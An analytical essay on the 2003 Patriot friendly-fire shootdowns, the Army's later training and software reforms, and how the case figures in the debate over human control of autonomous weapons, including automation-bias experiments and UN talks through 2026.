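After the war the Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This control replaced the makeshift practice of leaving launchers on standby. Armed Forces Journal describes it as a step back from fully automatic engagement.

Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shooting as Hawley describes it, because bringing a launcher to ready would no longer have been enough to fire a missile. It would have been much less likely to prevent the Tornado shooting, since an operator probably did consent to that launch.

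The Army also tried a new command post at battalion headquarters, the Fire Coordination Center, which resembled the combat information centre on an Aegis ship. If it worked, its staff would take over the firing decision from the small crew in each battery's van. Hawley saw this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. Before making that change, the Army had to find out whether the larger team would understand the situation better and could decide quickly enough.

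In the main test, in 2006, the Army tried out the command post and a software upgrade meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley's team evaluated the human side. They had become alarmed during the test unit's training, because the unit was completing the scheduled events without reaching its performance goals. During the test, friendly fire similar to that of 2003 was still "all-too-frequent". Tracks disappeared, the system matched tracks incorrectly, and units lost their network connections.

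The test cannot show that the new software was no better, or that poor training was to blame all along, because the Army changed the software and the command post at the same time and gave both to people who were not ready to use them. To separate the causes, the Army would have had to test well-trained and poorly trained crews on both the old and the new equipment. Hawley warned that the unit's poor preparation undermined the results. He also described the errors as frequent but did not count them, so the test cannot be compared with the 18 per cent rate in Iraq from his account.

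The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, later agreed. Armed Forces Journal quoted him in 2011 on what was then the most recent Patriot test, which he thought showed that the increasingly complex system required more expertise than Army training standards called for.

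This is good evidence of a mismatch, and it comes from officials outside Hawley's team. But the Army could fix the mismatch by training people better or making the system easier to operate, so Gilmore's finding supports Ding's argument as much as Hawley's.

A training trial came closer to isolating the effect of expertise. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school built a demonstration course around "deliberate practice", in which people repeatedly work on specific skills they need to improve. Expert operators taught soldiers from a working Patriot unit, using stand-alone training equipment. According to Armed Forces Journal, the course went well and the soldiers received it favourably. But the article gives no figures and does not report whether the soldiers became less likely to fire at friendly aircraft.

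The Army then adopted the easier half of the idea, letting units acquire the extra training equipment, but did little to change how they taught, which Hawley's team considered the most important reform. Under its personnel rules, the Army also kept moving people to new jobs before they had built much expertise.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems in both the system and the training, but Hawley was less satisfied a year later. He agreed that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions, and begun using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer. But he said the courses were not substantially longer and crews still moved on too soon to become truly proficient.

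He also reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met something they had not trained for. This supports his view that drills had made the crews brittle. But the software was brittle too, and both would be expected to fail in an unfamiliar situation.

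## What the case is used to argue about autonomous weapons

Writers on opposite sides of the debate over autonomous weapons cite the Patriot shootings. In this debate, an autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. People who want a treaty use the shootings to show that a human operator may have no real control over the weapon. Those who would rather rely on existing law and careful engineering see a failure of training and design that an army can correct. Hawley's report supports both sides in part, because he blames poor training but doubts that good training would be enough.

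### The case for binding rules

Many states and campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control, which means human involvement that governs the use of force. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence crews often lack it already. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

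They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. The weapons are too fast and complex for operators to think a decision through. Human control has also lost meaning over the years, as each software update automated a little more of the work.

Bode and Watts worry most about the long-term effect of air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use. They think decades of using these systems have created an unspoken norm that it is good enough for a person to have a few seconds to veto an attack. If diplomats write "human control" into a treaty without examining this practice, they may end up approving it.

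Their account of Patriot relies heavily on Hawley, including his "warm body" remark, so it does not independently support him. They add that since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system like Patriot uses lethal force, but nobody has ever defined the phrase. They also quote a book in which Scharre writes that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

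Bode and Watts conclude that international law should set three conditions for meaningful control, besides the ability to abort an attack:

- Operators understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
- They understand the situation around them well enough, with sources of information other than the system itself.
- They are able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it.

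The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably met none of these conditions. Their training had not covered the classification problem, they lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and the Army had taught them to trust the computer. Yet someone probably approved the shot, so a law requiring only human approval would have changed nothing. This is the best argument for spelling out what the operator needs, but such a law would be hard to enforce. An inspector could check a training syllabus or a data link, but would struggle to check whether an operator is really scrutinising anything.

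Another of their cases is less clearly about automation. In January 2020, the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 air defence system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach their superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse the two. If so, the mistake was largely human. The case supports the demand for time and information, but it doesn't show that automation took control away from anyone.

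### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense sets a more flexible standard in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its policy on autonomy in weapons, which replaced a 2012 directive. The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Each system must also go through rigorous software checks and realistic tests, and the military must establish training, doctrine and procedures for it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* still cited the 2023 text as American policy in May 2026.

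The word "appropriate" allows the level of human judgment to vary with the threat. A crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles may need to leave more to the computer than a crew watching a single aircraft. But the word also leaves officials free to decide that very little judgment is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the 2012 wording and missing a chance to clarify it. The wording is vague in much the same way as "positive human control", a phrase Hawley complained about.

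The rules on testing and training are more concrete, and they address much of what went wrong in 2003. In their Georgetown study of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues also conclude that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better procedures. But a test protects people only if someone is willing to delay or restrict the weapon when it fails. Testers had found Patriot's misclassification problem before the war, and the Army went to war without fixing it.

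### Attacks that leave no time for approval

Hawley accepts that people cannot approve every shot in a saturation attack. In a footnote, Bode and Watts quote his complaint about the Air Force's approval rule, but the complaint creates a problem for their proposal. If the law required an operator to be able to scrutinise each target, it would forbid the defence that protects the operator when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to scrutinise them.

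People might keep control by limiting in advance what the weapon may fire at, where and for how long. A commander might allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, because they carry no pilots. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting, though, the batteries were under roughly that limit, and it failed because of a false missile track. Restricting targets therefore works only as far as the system can recognise them.

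Bode and Watts similarly argue that control at the moment of firing is decisive. That seems right when operators have time to exercise it, but otherwise a limit set in advance is probably the only control available. It then makes sense to tighten that limit, for example by keeping friendly aircraft out of the area while automatic fire is on.

### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed these questions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. A group of government experts has been drafting a possible agreement. In December 2025, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life, as well as realistic testing and training for operators. The draft combined the campaigners' term, "control," with the Pentagon's, "judgment," but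 "context-appropriate" left open how much of either a state must provide.

Campaigners and humanitarian organisations tried to make the text firmer. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wanted to keep a paragraph with specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control".

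The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair in a United Nations transcript. But the agreed text may settle little. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control".

In November, a review conference of the convention failed to start treaty negotiations. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. ThePrint reported that both countries argue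 existing law is enough. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

### Does human approval add protection?

Both sides assume that the right kind of human involvement makes a weapon safer. Researchers have begun to test this assumption in experiments where people can accept or reject a computer's advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The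 researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and people who know more are less so. The bias did not simply fall as people learned more about AI, so a short introduction to a system might leave operators trusting it more than they should.

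In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

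Those percentages understate the danger because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates a rate of about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public. The model adjusts for age, sex, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds. Without the adjustment for skill, much of the difference between the groups could be due to skill, since the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers.

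This gives some support to the view that military education helps, but training may not be the cause, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They were volunteers from one American academy, took the test three years later, and had chosen a military career. The result is also based on only 20 cases of cadets following bad advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. However, the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so a "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets could not have known that, and it is usually reasonable to trust a well-tested system more. But Patriot's crews had received similar assurances about their computer, and those assurances were partly wrong.

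Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that people distrust good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 524 trials with any AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. The researchers may therefore have counted cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it as rejecting good advice.

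An experiment with practising professionals gives better evidence that people can underuse a computer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the case that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped.

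The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have made a similar mistake. The missing IFF reply had helped produce the missile symbol, but the crew may have treated it as independent confirmation that the symbol was correct.

Experience does not reliably solve these problems either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a paper that cites the Patriot shootings as a military example, describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI. But it also cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss something the automation had failed to report.

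The evidence suggests that human approval adds protection when the person has information the machine lacks and time to use it. People in the aircraft experiment had the picture in front of them, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a symbol on a screen, so asking the crew to approve the shot added much less. This favours Bode and Watts's demand for separate sources of information over a simple rule that a human must consent. It also favours spending on data links and IFF, which the Pentagon could do without a treaty.

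### From a survey to a crew under fire

The aircraft experiment probably overstates how well people would check the computer in a Patriot battery. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so they had already thought about the target, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's label first. Designers could ask operators for their own judgment before showing them the label, though there might not be time for this during a missile attack.

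The AI in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. Real systems are right far more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. A crew that has watched a system work for months has much better reason to trust it than a student has after ten pictures, so the crew may be less ready for a rare mistake.

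Pressure is harder to reproduce. The seven-second limit made people hurry, but nobody in the study thought a missile was about to kill them. The cadets received a few bonus points towards a course for taking part. They also worked alone, whereas Patriot's operators work in a crew and take orders from battalion. Fear might make a crew trust the computer more, or make them see threats that the computer does not report, as on the *Vincennes*. The survey cannot show which is more likely.

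The experiment measured automation bias only as following bad advice, which resembles what happened in the Tornado shooting. It did not test failure to intervene, which is the danger in automatic mode. If Hawley is right that no one meant to fire on the F/A-18, the experiment has little bearing on that case.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Much of the current debate is about weapons that use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples. Patriot in 2003 used fixed rules instead. Bode and Watts write that its algorithm "was trained on a data set" that lacked specificity, but the British inquiry they cite describes classification criteria, which were too broad.

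Hawley's points about people mostly apply to weapons that use neural networks as well. A crew with a minute to decide has the same problem whether a written rule or a neural network produced the symbol on its display, and the arithmetic of false alarms is the same. Operators of either kind of system can lose skills, stop checking and approve things they do not understand.

The remedies carry over less well to weapons that use machine learning. The British board could identify the faulty criteria and recommend narrower ones, and McCarthy thought the crew could have typed the narrower ones in. A learned classifier usually has no single rule to correct, so engineers may have to retrain it and then test for new errors elsewhere. Bode and Watts want operators to be taught a system's weaknesses, which is also harder if the engineers do not know them.

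Machine learning might also reduce some errors. A system trained on many flight paths could recognise a jet coming in to land better than Patriot's rules do. But it could fail on a flight path unlike those in its training data, and the mistake might be less obvious. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI systems often err by producing plausible but false outputs. The 2003 shootdowns can't show which kind of system would make fewer mistakes.

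How a weapon is used matters as much as its software. American forces now use AI to help choose targets on the ground. According to Kahn and colleagues, one US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines and analyses battlefield data, so that twenty people could do roughly the work that took more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly also used it in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

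Patriot is an imperfect guide to choosing targets on the ground. Its victims were friendly aircraft, which carry transponders, and civilians on the ground have no equivalent. A Patriot crew also has to act before a ballistic missile arrives, whereas a commander choosing a building to bomb can often wait. Hawley accepts automatic fire because a person would be too slow to stop the attack, and that reason usually does not apply to bombing a building.
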